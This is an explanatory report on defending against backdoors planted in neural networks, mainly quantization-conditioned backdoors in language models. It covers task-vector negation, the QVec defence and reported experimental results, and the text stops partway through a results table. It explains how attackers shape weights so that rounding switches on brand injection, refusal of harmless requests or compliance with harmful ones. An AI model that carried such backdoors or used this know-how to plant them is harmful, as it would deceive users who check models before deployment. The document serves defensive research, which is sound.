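# Weight differences between two versions of a model as a defence against hidden behaviours

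## What is a weight difference, and how can compression change what a model does?

A neural network stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers called weights. If two networks have the same architecture, meaning the same layers of the same sizes, each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. Subtracting one list from the other, number by number, gives the weight difference. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed using weight differences as a defence against behaviours that an attacker has hidden in a model. They reasoned that if one version of a model misbehaves and another does not, the cause must lie in the differences between their weights, and that cancelling or repairing those differences might remove the behaviour without affecting the rest of the model.

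The proposal applies in two main settings. In the first, the harmful behaviour appears only after someone compresses the model, and the weight difference is between the compressed and uncompressed versions. In the second, extra training introduces the behaviour, and the difference is between the model before and after that training.

### Weights, fine-tuning and quantization

Most of the weights in a modern language model are in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by its matrix W and passes the product Wa to the next layer. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this fact in *Watch the Weights* to work out what a weight difference does inside one layer. If two versions of the layer receive the same input, their outputs differ by exactly the weight difference multiplied by that input. The relation is less simple across a whole network, because changes to earlier layers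 also alter the inputs to later ones.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, called the base, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It is cheap enough to be very common. Zhong and Raghunathan report more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on the Hugging Face download site in July 2025. Publishers often release the weights without the training data, so a user who wants to know what a model learned from fine-tuning has little to examine except the weights.

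Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with 8, 4 or even 2 bits, instead of the 16 or 32 that training usually leaves. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026, *OneComp*). The saving can let the model fit on a single accelerator chip. The smaller model can also run faster, since the hardware often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them.

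Four bits can express only 16 values. The quantizer therefore lays a grid of 16 evenly spaced values over the range of the weights and replaces each weight by the nearest grid value. The distance between neighbouring grid values is the rounding step, s. Leaving aside an offset that some formats add, the rule for a single weight w is

Q(w) = s × round(w / s),

where "round" gives the nearest whole number. Take weights that lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen grid values cover that range with 15 gaps, so s = 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. With 8 bits there are 256 grid values and the step shrinks to about 0.006. With 2 bits there are four, and the step grows to 0.5.

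A weight between two grid values is at most half a step from the nearer one, so rounding moves it by at most s/2, which is 0.05 in the 4-bit example. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) states the same bound, with an error of zero for a weight already on a grid value and s/2 for a weight exactly midway between two. Ichikawa and colleagues note that a weight outside the range of the grid goes to the outermost grid value and can therefore move by more than s/2.

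Language-model quantizers commonly split each row of a matrix into groups of 128 weights and compute a separate step for each group from its smallest and largest weights. One unusually large weight therefore makes rounding coarser for the whole group, which one later attack exploits.

### Four weights and a silenced unit

In this report, W stands for the weights of the full-precision model that the publisher released, and Q(W) for those weights after quantization. The weight difference made by compression is δ = Q(W) − W. The rounding error, e = W − Q(W), is δ with the signs reversed. An example with four weights and a step of 0.1 shows the arithmetic.

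| | W | Q(W) | δ = Q(W) − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.34 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| Second weight | 0.27 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| Third weight | −0.12 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| Fourth weight | 0.449 | 0.4 | −0.049 |
| Sum | 0.939 | 0.9 | −0.039 |

Every entry of δ is within the bound of 0.05. The fourth comes close to it because 0.449 is just below 0.45, the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.5.

Suppose these weights belong to one unit of a network, its four inputs all equal 1, and the unit makes the model refuse a request whenever the weighted sum exceeds 0.92. At full precision the sum is 0.939, so the model refuses. After quantization the sum is 0.9, so the unit no longer triggers a refusal. No single weight changed much, but together the changes lowered the sum by 0.039, and it had been only 0.019 above the threshold.

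Real models do not keep refusal in a single unit with four inputs, and ordinary quantization seldom does this much damage, because rounding errors of opposite sign tend to cancel. For a unit with 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and a rounding step of 0.1, rounding could shift the sum by up to 4,096 × 0.05 = 204.8 if every error had the same sign. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the typical shift would be 0.1 × √(4,096/12), or about 1.85. We can therefore infer little about the change in behaviour from the bound on each weight, and an attacker who can make the errors line up could shift the sum far more than ordinary rounding typically would.

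A quantizer can also round a weight to the farther of the two neighbouring values. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes rounding as dividing the weight by s, rounding down, then adding either 0 or 1. Nearest rounding picks whichever result is closer. For the weight 0.27, the candidates are 0.2 and 0.3, and choosing 0.2 would give an error of 0.07, which is above s/2 but below s. Some of the defences use this choice.

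### Backdoors that compression activates

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a condition the attacker chose is met. In an ordinary backdoor, the condition is that the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) studies image classifiers whose trigger is a patch covering 1% of the pixels. The classifier labels ordinary images correctly but assigns the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch.

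A quantization-conditioned backdoor, a term that Li and colleagues introduced, also requires someone to quantize the model before the trigger works. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) defines it as a backdoor where the full-precision model answers correctly whether or not the input contains the trigger, while the quantized model answers clean inputs correctly but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. A user who tests the model before quantizing it therefore sees no sign of the backdoor in its answers, even if they know the trigger and include it in their tests.

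Attacks on language models don't use a trigger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes quantization itself as the activating condition. The full-precision model responds normally to everyday prompts and the quantized model misbehaves on the same prompts, so the attack has to meet only two requirements instead of the four. Seo and colleagues study three such behaviours: the model inserts a company's name into its answers, refuses harmless requests, or complies with harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. Yang and colleagues add a fourth, in which a code-writing model starts to produce insecure programs.

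The defence papers describe a similar threat. An attacker controls a model's training and publishes the full-precision weights, for instance on a public download site. A user downloads and checks the weights, quantizes the model to fit the available hardware and deploys the quantized version. The attacker cannot choose the user's quantization settings, so they target common formats, such as 8-bit or 4-bit quantization with nearest rounding.

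Standard backdoor detection works poorly against this sequence. The backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model, so there is nothing to detect. Li and colleagues point out that many methods also fail on the quantized model because they rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. Gradients don't propagate well through quantized weights, which can only jump from one grid value to the next.

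Yang and colleagues assume that the user's quantization software has not been tampered with and that it rounds by a fixed rule, with no randomness. The user can then compute δ exactly by running the quantizer once and doing one subtraction.

Two attacks recur in the early tests. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong and colleagues, 2021) became a standard test for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues used it with two other attacks on such models. Seo and colleagues credit *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) as the first demonstration on large language models. Yang and colleagues tested their defence against both attacks.

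### Attack success and utility

One of the two quantities that experiments in this field report is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. For an image classifier, it is the percentage of triggered images to which the model gives the attacker's label. Li and colleagues exclude images that actually belong under that label. For a language model, the way success is measured depends on the behaviour. Seo and colleagues count an injection as successful when the response contains the word "McDonald's". To score refusals, they have a second language model judge each response.

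Utility is a model's ordinary performance. For image models, it means clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. For language models, it means scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

Measuring a model's utility alone does not reveal this kind of attack. When Yang and colleagues tested an attacked version of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the attacker's keyword occurred in 0.07% of responses at full precision and in 92.9% after 8-bit quantization. The MMLU score barely changed, from 39.0 to 39.3. Image models show the same pattern. When Li and colleagues tested the attack from *Qu-ANTI-zation* on an image classifier, the 8-bit version had an attack success rate of 99.16% and still labelled 91.72% of clean images correctly.

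An ASR also has to be compared with a baseline. In Yang and colleagues' refusal test, Gemma-2B refused 1.6% of harmless requests at full precision and 25.9% after 8-bit quantization, so a defence that lowered the quantized model's rate to 1.6% would have removed the attack's entire effect.

Researchers can compute an ASR because they planted the behaviour themselves, but a user who downloads an unknown model cannot. Seo and colleagues assume a defender in this position, who does not know whether the model is compromised, which attack was used or what behaviour to look for, and who has only a small set of harmless prompts. This defender can measure utility before and after a repair but cannot directly check whether the repair worked. A defence that must be tuned using the ASR therefore requires knowledge that this defender lacks.

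### Which two versions does the defender hold?

A weight difference requires two models, and its contents depend on how the two came to differ. For the defence, one of them must be a reference model, which the defender trusts or can at least observe behaving well. In each pair below, the difference is the suspect model's weights minus the reference model's weights.

| Versions compared | What the difference contains | Reference model |
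|---|---|---|
| Suspect model and its own compressed copy | The rounding of every weight, harmful and harmless alike | The full-precision model, whose behaviour looks normal although an attacker shaped its weights |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | Everything that the extra training changed, wanted or planted | The base, if the defender trusts its publisher |
| Backdoored model and a clean twin with the same task | The backdoor, plus any other change that separates the two training runs | The clean twin, if one exists |

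The compression pair is the easiest to obtain, since anyone with the full-precision model can make the compressed copy. It is also the only pair whose difference has a known bound, because no entry of δ exceeds half a step unless clipping occurs. Its weakness is that the reference, the full-precision model, may itself be harmful. Seo and colleagues accept that model as a guide because its computation is benign, even though the attacker has tampered with its weights. This holds only if the attacker has kept the full-precision behaviour clean. In one of their test configurations, a Gemma-2-2B model with a planted tendency to comply with harmful requests, the full-precision version already complied in 66.67% of cases, so a defender who restored its behaviour would have restored the harm too. Seo and colleagues excluded this configuration from their results.

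When comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, the base can be a sound reference, but the difference is harder to interpret. Zhong and Raghunathan consider models fine-tuned on ordinary examples mixed with some malicious ones. The difference, which other researchers call a task vector, combines the effects of both, and its numbers don't show which examples caused which change.

Subtracting the weights of a clean twin, a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, would come closest to isolating the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues define their "backdoor vector" as the backdoored model's weights minus the clean twin's, so what the two models learned in common should largely cancel. Outside the laboratory, defenders rarely have a clean twin, and those who did could deploy it instead of repairing the suspect model. Seo and colleagues use clean twins only to diagnose what an attack did, not to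 build the repair. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) instead estimates the trigger's contribution by training the suspect model further on examples that carry the trigger, so the defender must have such examples.

Subtracting any of these differences in full recovers the other model exactly, which gains the defender almost nothing. Q(W) − δ is W again, which behaves well but is back to its original size. A fine-tuned model minus its whole difference is the base model, without the skills that fine-tuning added. A backdoored model minus the twin difference is the clean twin, which the defender must already have had. The proposed defences therefore subtract only a fraction of the difference, apply it before rounding, borrow a difference from another model, or repair a few of its directions. All of these depend on the harmful part being at least roughly separable from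 everything else in the list.

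## Why might subtracting a weight difference remove a behaviour?

The idea that a weight difference can hold a behaviour comes from research on cheap ways to edit models. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2022, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on one task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is

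τ = θ₁ − θ₀.

An edited model has the weights θ₀ + ατ, where the scaling coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the edit. At α = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0.5 the weights are halfway between those of the base model and the fine-tuned one. Adding the vectors of several tasks to one base model can produce a model that performs all of them without further training. Using a negative α, which is called negation, should make the model worse at the task without affecting its other abilities.

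In the negation experiments, researchers subtract a scaled copy of τ from the base model, which gives θ₀ − ατ, a set of weights that no training run produced. This goes further than undoing the fine-tuning, which only returns the base model. They hypothesise that if moving the weights in one direction improves a skill, moving them in the opposite direction will remove it.

### How much negation removes

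In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) ran Ilharco and colleagues' benchmark on three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions and can therefore classify images it was not specifically trained for. The eight target tasks included recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each task, they fine-tuned CLIP, subtracted the task vector from the base model, and looked for the lowest accuracy on the target task that still kept 95% of the accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection used as the control task. The averages over the eight tasks were as follows.

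| CLIP version | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 24.0% | 63.4% | 60.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 19.2% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on the target fell by half or more, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by three or four points. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports similar target accuracies of 24.0%, 20.4% and 20.6% for the same method.

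However, the edited models kept much of the skill, since untrained networks of the same three designs score about 5% on these tasks. Unlike the researchers, a defender may not be able to measure the target behaviour while choosing α, or to obtain τ by training on that behaviour alone. ImageNet was also the only control task, so the experiment could reveal only damage that affects ImageNet accuracy.

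### When subtraction is exact

A linear model shows when subtraction removes one behaviour and leaves another untouched. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With two weights,

f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ now stand for the individual weights. Subtracting ατ lowers the output for an input x by exactly α(τ₁x₁ + τ₂x₂), whatever the other weights happen to be. The edit therefore leaves a second behaviour unchanged if τ₁x₁ + τ₂x₂ = 0 for every input that the second behaviour involves.

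Suppose a base model has the weights (2, 0), and its output is the dot product of its weights and the input. An ordinary input is (1, 0). A trigger input is (0, 1), and the model shows an unwanted behaviour if its output on the trigger reaches 3. Malicious fine-tuning adds τ = (0, 3), so the weights become (2, 3) and the outputs are 2 on the ordinary input and 3 on the trigger. Subtracting τ returns the trigger output to 0, which removes the behaviour. The ordinary output stays at 2 because the ordinary input multiplies the second weight by 0.

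Now let the ordinary input be (1, 1), so that both behaviours use the second weight. Suppose the fine-tuning also taught a useful skill that requires an output of 5 on this input.

| Model | Weights | Output on ordinary input (1, 1) | Output on harmful input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | (2, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| Half the difference subtracted | (2, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
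| Whole difference subtracted | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| A different repair | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |

Every reduction in the harmful output now reduces the useful output by the same amount. The last row shows that some weights do keep the skill and remove the harm. But reaching them from the fine-tuned model requires a change of (3, −3), which is not a multiple of (0, 3), so a defender who can only choose α cannot reach them.

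Language models seem to have a similar problem. Ilharco and colleagues used negation to make generated text less toxic, and Pawlak and colleagues cite this result as a reason to treat backdoors in the same way. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) tried negation on Llama-2-7B, with vectors from fine-tuning on two collections of toxic text. Subtracting the full vectors did not reduce toxicity effectively. The paper attributes the failure to a component that the toxic vectors shared with vectors for other tasks, so that removing the toxicity also harmed reasoning and general knowledge. It then compared the toxic vectors with those of seven other models, fine-tuned on unrelated material such as physics books and novels, and removed what they had in common. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks, so the full weight difference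 had contained the unwanted behaviour mixed with components that other tasks needed.

A second difficulty is that real networks are not linear, so the effect of subtracting a vector can depend on what else the model has learned. Suppose a model's output is the product θ₁ × θ₂ and its weights are (1, 1), giving an output of 1. Subtracting the vector (0, 1) lowers the output by 1. If another task has already changed the weights to (2, 1), the same subtraction lowers the output by 2. Small changes interact less. Adding 0.1 to each of the original weights gives an output of 1.21, close to the 1.2 predicted by adding up the two separate effects.

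Some researchers had suggested that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a large network behaves almost like a linear one, and that this explains task arithmetic. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the suggestion by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the base,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. When they added all eight task vectors to the real ViT-B/32 network, its average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. The same vectors raised the linear approximation only to 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the network was doing some of the work. The approximation was nevertheless better at forgetting, with a target accuracy of 14.8% after negation, against 24.0% for the real network. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start lowered this to 10.9%. A defender cannot make use of that last improvement,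 because someone else has already trained the suspect model.

### Weight disentanglement

Since linearity could not explain the results, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a weaker condition. They called it weight disentanglement. For two task vectors, it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂).

Each task has its own set of inputs, and the sets do not overlap. The term g₁ is zero for every input outside the first set, and g₂ is zero for every input outside the second. The term g₀ covers all remaining inputs and is zero inside both sets. If the first task is recognising cars and the second is reading digits, only g₁ contributes to the output for a picture of a car, so adding or subtracting the digit vector does not change that output. The terms can be non-linear in the weights, so the definition covers networks that the linear explanation does not.

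Disentanglement limits which tasks an edit affects, but it does not guarantee that the edit has the desired effect. In a disentangled model, subtracting the digit vector cannot harm the recognition of cars, but the model might still read digits well afterwards.

The definition also requires the two behaviours to have different inputs. Image backdoors fit this condition well because an image either contains the trigger or does not, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* applies the formula to clean and triggered images in CLIP. The compression attacks on language models work without a trigger, so no division of the inputs separates harmful from normal behaviour, and the formula does not guarantee that removing one will preserve the other.

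Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error to measure how close a model comes to the ideal. They calculate the share of inputs from the first task on which the model with both vectors gives a different answer from the model with only the first vector. They do the same for the second task and add the two shares. In CLIP, the error was low in a small region around the base model and rose when both scaling coefficients exceeded 1. This is consistent with experience that task arithmetic works best with small edits.

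The architecture does not ensure a low error. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with the same architecture but started from random weights instead of CLIP's pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on one task at a time gave an average accuracy of 48.5%, so each vector did encode a skill. Adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. The researchers concluded that models acquire disentanglement during pre-training. It has to be measured for each model, set of tasks and range of α.

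Why pre-training has this effect remains unclear. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the definition of disentanglement describes the ideal outcome without explaining what causes it. The paper proves that a more basic property of a model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). That property is too abstract to enforce directly, so the paper's method, OrthoReg, encourages orthogonality instead, which improved several forms of task arithmetic. OrthoReg could help a developer who wants an editable model, but an attacker who controls the training has no reason to use it.

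### What has been proved about negation

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out which pairs of tasks allow subtraction to succeed in a non-linear model. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer and one attention head. Each task is to give an input of several tokens one of two labels, depending on whether a pattern μ or its opposite, −μ, occurs more often among the tokens. The other tokens don't affect the label.

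A single number, the correlation ρ = μ₁ · μ₂, describes how two tasks are related. It lies between −1 and 1. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ = 0, aligned if ρ is positive and contradictory if ρ is negative. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider a model with weights θ₀ + τ₁ + ατ₂ and ask which values of α leave it good at the first task and bad at the second.

For irrelevant tasks, any α of zero or below works, although the bound on the first task's error grows slowly with the size of α. For contradictory tasks, a negative α works as long as its size stays below a limit of the order of 1/ρ². For aligned tasks, the guarantee holds only if ρ is sufficiently far below 1 and α is between zero and a small positive number. For these tasks, the theorem therefore supports leaving the second vector out, or nearly out, but not subtracting it from a model that never contained it.

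The proof needs strong assumptions. The network must be wide relative to the number of irrelevant patterns, which must be at right angles to one another and to μ. Fine-tuning must use large enough batches and run long enough to reach a small error on each task. The theorem also assumes that τ₁ and τ₂ are known separately, each from its own training run, but a defender with a single suspect model has at best their sum.

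The researchers checked the predictions on a larger network, a vision transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones. They coloured the digits red or green. In the first task, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even ones were green. In the second task, the colours were uninformative, followed nearly the same rule or followed the opposite rule. They tried values of α from −1 to 2 and kept the one with the largest gap between the two accuracies.

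| Second task | Measured correlation | Best α for unlearning | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.164 | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |

Guessing between two labels is right about 50% of the time, so the model had lost the irrelevant task. It kept the first task almost intact. For the aligned task, no α in the range removed the second skill while preserving the first. In the contradictory case, the model was wrong about 95% of the time, so it had learned the opposite rule rather than forgotten the task. A defender would want the model to return to normal behaviour, not to an inverted version of the attack.

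Alignment also mattered in a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book alone and measured how closely the model's text still matched each book. The match fell by 37.23% for the target book, 34.71% for the other Harry Potter book, and 15.13% for *Pride and Prejudice*, which was less correlated with the target.

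Some planted behaviours probably share mechanisms with behaviours worth keeping. For example, a model that refuses harmless requests may do so using many of the same mechanisms it uses to refuse harmful ones. If so, subtracting the unwanted refusals would tend to weaken the wanted ones too, and the MMLU score might not show the loss.

### From a training goal to a rounding rule

All of this evidence concerns vectors that came from training. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a task, so the accumulated change is connected to that task. The proof by Li, Zhang and colleagues depends on this connection. They show that fine-tuning produces a large group of strong weight changes along μ or −μ, and that the remaining changes are small.

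The compression difference δ = Q(W) − W has no such origin. The quantizer would apply the same rounding rule to any other list of numbers, so in an ordinary model we have no reason to expect the pattern of rounding up and down to correspond to a task. Yang and colleagues, whose defence subtracts a multiple of δ before quantization, call δ a malicious task vector. That description can be right only if the attacker arranged the weights so that rounding them would produce the behaviour.

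One way to arrange them shows what δ could then contain. Suppose an attacker first trains a harmful model with weights H. The attacker then trains it to behave well, but keeps every weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same grid value. The result is the released model W, and Q(W) = Q(H). The compression difference splits into two parts:

δ = Q(H) − W = (Q(H) − H) + (H − W).

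The first part is the ordinary rounding error of the harmful model. The second part, H − W, is the difference between a harmful and a well-behaved model and, like a task vector, comes from training. For example, with a rounding step of 0.1, a weight that is 0.34 in H and 0.26 in W rounds to 0.3 in both. The trained part of the difference is +0.08 and the rounding part is −0.04, so δ is +0.04. The defender can compute only δ, because the attacker never publishes H.

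## How does QVec use the compression difference to cancel a hidden behaviour?

The language-model attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) arranges the weights in this way. It keeps each weight within an interval that suits three common quantization formats at once, so quantizing the released model in any of them gives the same result as quantizing the harmful model H.

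In such a model, adding δ to W switches on the harmful behaviour. QVec, a defence that Yang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, applies the reasoning behind task arithmetic and subtracts a multiple of δ from the full-precision weights before quantizing them. The goal is a model as small as Q(W) but without the planted behaviour.

### The procedure

The defender needs the full-precision weights, the quantizer and a small validation set for measuring utility. QVec then has six steps.

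1. Quantize the model once to obtain Q(W).
2. Compute δ = Q(W) − W.
3. For each value of α on a list chosen in advance, form W' = W − αδ and quantize it to obtain Q(W').
4. Measure the utility of W' and Q(W'), and discard any α for which either has fallen too far.
5. From the remaining values, choose the α with the lowest attack success rate. If none remain, set α = 0.
6. Deploy Q(W') for the chosen α.

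Quantizing W' can give a different result from quantizing W because subtracting αδ moves each weight away from its grid value. With a rounding step of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 has δ = −0.04, so at α = 0.3 it becomes 0.352 and rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3.

A tolerance τ determines how much utility the defender is willing to lose. A value of α passes only if

utility of Q(W') ≥ τ × utility of Q(W), and

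utility of W' ≥ τ × utility of W.

Yang and colleagues measured utility by validation accuracy for image classifiers and by MMLU for language models. In the image experiments, they set τ to 0.95 or 0.98. If the undefended quantized classifier labels 90% of images correctly, the corrected one must label at least 85.5% correctly when τ is 0.95 and at least 88.2% when τ is 0.98.

Yang and colleagues derive the formula for W' from a principle of minimal change. Ideally, the defender would find the smallest change to W that stops quantization from activating the backdoor, but nobody can check that condition without knowing what the backdoor does. They therefore require instead that W' stay close to W and that the gap between W' and Q(W') be small, which can be checked without that knowledge. They assume that δ, measured at W, gives the main direction of this gap, and they move the weights in the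 opposite direction. This last step is a heuristic. Subtracting δ widens the gap for each weight until the weight starts rounding to a different value, so the case for the formula depends on experiments.

QVec requires no training. Yang and colleagues say it needs one quantization pass to find δ, plus a lightweight search. A search over ten values of α would need ten more quantizations and 22 utility measurements, including those for W and Q(W). This is quick for a small image classifier but slower for a language model, because each measurement requires running MMLU.

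### Evidence that δ is more than rounding noise

Yang and colleagues compared how quantization affects attacked and clean models to support their description of δ as a malicious task vector.

They first measured the backdoor loss for each prompt before and after quantization. This loss is low when a model readily produces the output that the attacker wants. In attacked models, quantization lowered the loss consistently across prompts. In clean models, the loss changed little and usually rose slightly. This confirms that δ as a whole moves an attacked model towards the planted behaviour, but any successful attack of this kind would give the same result, because it is designed to make quantization produce that behaviour. The result doesn't show whether the harmful part of δ can be separated from the rest.

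Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the backdoor loss responds to small changes in the weights. For each layer, they divided the length of the loss gradient after quantization by its length before. The ratio stayed near 1 in most layers of clean models and exceeded 1 in most layers of attacked ones. They conclude that training shaped the attacked models so that rounding moves their weights in directions that affect the backdoor. However, the length of a gradient does not indicate its direction. For small changes, quantization changes the loss by approximately δ · ∇L(W), where δ is the change in the weights and ∇L(W) is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the full-precision weights. A direct test of alignment would therefore compare the direction of δ with that of the gradient.

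When Yang and colleagues moved the weights gradually from W towards Q(W), the behaviour changed gradually from benign to malicious, as expected if δ acted like a task vector. They also shuffled the entries of δ within each layer. The shuffled version worked best at an α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the original.

Li and colleagues had already found a link between rounding errors and backdoors in image classifiers. In one such classifier, an 8-bit ResNet-18, they reversed the rounding direction for the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, while accuracy changed much less. At 4 bits, the results varied more, and the same change could seriously reduce accuracy.

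### Correcting one third of the network at a time

To find out where the behaviour is located, Yang and colleagues applied the correction to parts of Gemma-2B. They divided the model's 18 blocks, which process the text one after another, into early, middle and late groups of six, and subtracted αδ from the weight matrices of only one group.

Correcting either the early or the middle group of layers made the ASR drop sharply at an α of about 0.4. In the late group, the ASR fell more gradually and roughly linearly. The researchers then raised α for the late group to as much as 4.0 and report that this produced the strongest suppression of all. They conclude that the effect of δ is spread across the layers, but that attackers tend to place the rule for producing the harmful output in later layers.

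The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. No entry of δ exceeds half a rounding step, so a weight moves by at most a fifth of a step at α = 0.4 but can move by two steps at α = 4. The strong result for the late group therefore came from a much larger change. A behaviour that depends on all three groups would also fail whichever group the defender disturbed, so a drop in ASR after correcting one group does not show that the behaviour is located there. A low ASR on its own also does not rule out general damage, since a model that can no longer write coherent text will not produce the attacker's text either.

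### Results on image classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested QVec on three image networks: ResNet-18, VGG13 and MobileNetV2. They used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in 10 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. One attack came from *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong and colleagues, 2021), which plants behaviours using a training method meant to make models tolerate rounding. The other was Egashira and colleagues' attack, applied to images. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times and averaged the results.

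QVec's clearest success was on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with Qu-ANTI-zation. At τ = 0.95, QVec reduced the ASR from 98.24% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. At τ = 0.98, the ASR was 0.43% and clean accuracy was 91.52%, higher than without the defence. The table shows this case and some of the harder ones, with clean accuracy first and ASR second, both in per cent.

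| Model and data | Attack and format | No defence | QVec, τ = 0.95 | QVec, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | 90.23 / 98.24 | 88.83 / 0.14 | 91.52 / 0.43 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit | 92.73 / 97.52 | 88.34 / 1.79 | 91.40 / 1.74 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | 60.26 / 99.69 | 56.64 / 1.48 | 58.39 / 1.54 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Egashira, 4-bit | 58.83 / 96.60 | 56.95 / 10.03 | no α passed |
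| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Egashira, 4-bit | 92.87 / 97.34 | 87.53 / 9.30 | 90.94 / 18.20 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit | 67.92 / 97.88 | 79.60 / 11.07 | 82.17 / 14.30 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | Egashira, 4-bit | 32.58 / 98.15 | 30.98 / 12.86 | 32.43 / 1.69 |

Yang and colleagues say the correction consistently reduces attack success to near zero, which fits most 8-bit results, but several 4-bit models still gave the attacker's label to about one in ten triggered images, or more. Accuracy also did not always stay within the tolerance. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under the Egashira attack, the corrected model reached 87.53%, below the threshold of 88.2% (95% of the undefended accuracy). Differences between the validation and test images may explain the shortfall.

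When no α passes, QVec falls back to α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged. This happened with the 4-bit ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet at τ = 0.98. A user who followed the procedure would have deployed the backdoored model, with its ASR of 96.60%. It would be safer not to deploy the quantized model, since a failed search is no evidence that the model is clean.

Two earlier defences did better than QVec in some settings and worse in others. EFRAP, which Li and colleagues built on their rounding experiments, learns which weights to round the other way. LAC, from *Purifying Quantization-Conditioned Backdoors via Layer-Wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the output of each quantized layer to resemble that of the full-precision layer. On the 4-bit MobileNetV2 that Qu-ANTI-zation had attacked on CIFAR-10, both defences beat QVec on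 ASR, which they left below 1.5%, and on accuracy, which was around 85%. On the 8-bit ResNet-18 from the first row of the table, LAC kept more accuracy than QVec, at 93.44%, but left an ASR of 9.22%.

### Results on language models

The language-model experiments used Gemma-2B, the attack by Egashira and colleagues, and three quantization formats. LLM.int8() stores weights with 8 bits. FP4 and NF4 use 4 bits and space their 16 values unevenly, and NF4's spacing is designed for weights that follow a bell curve. Yang and colleagues gave each model 1,500 everyday instructions and counted how often it inserted the attacker's keyword or refused to answer, with GPT-4 judging the refusals.

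They compared QVec with Gaussian noise, a simple defence that adds a small random number to every weight before quantization. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, which Egashira and colleagues had found to work well on another model, Phi-2. The table gives the rate of the planted behaviour first and the MMLU score second.

| Behaviour and format | Full precision | Attacked and quantized | With noise | With QVec |
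|---|---|---|---|---|
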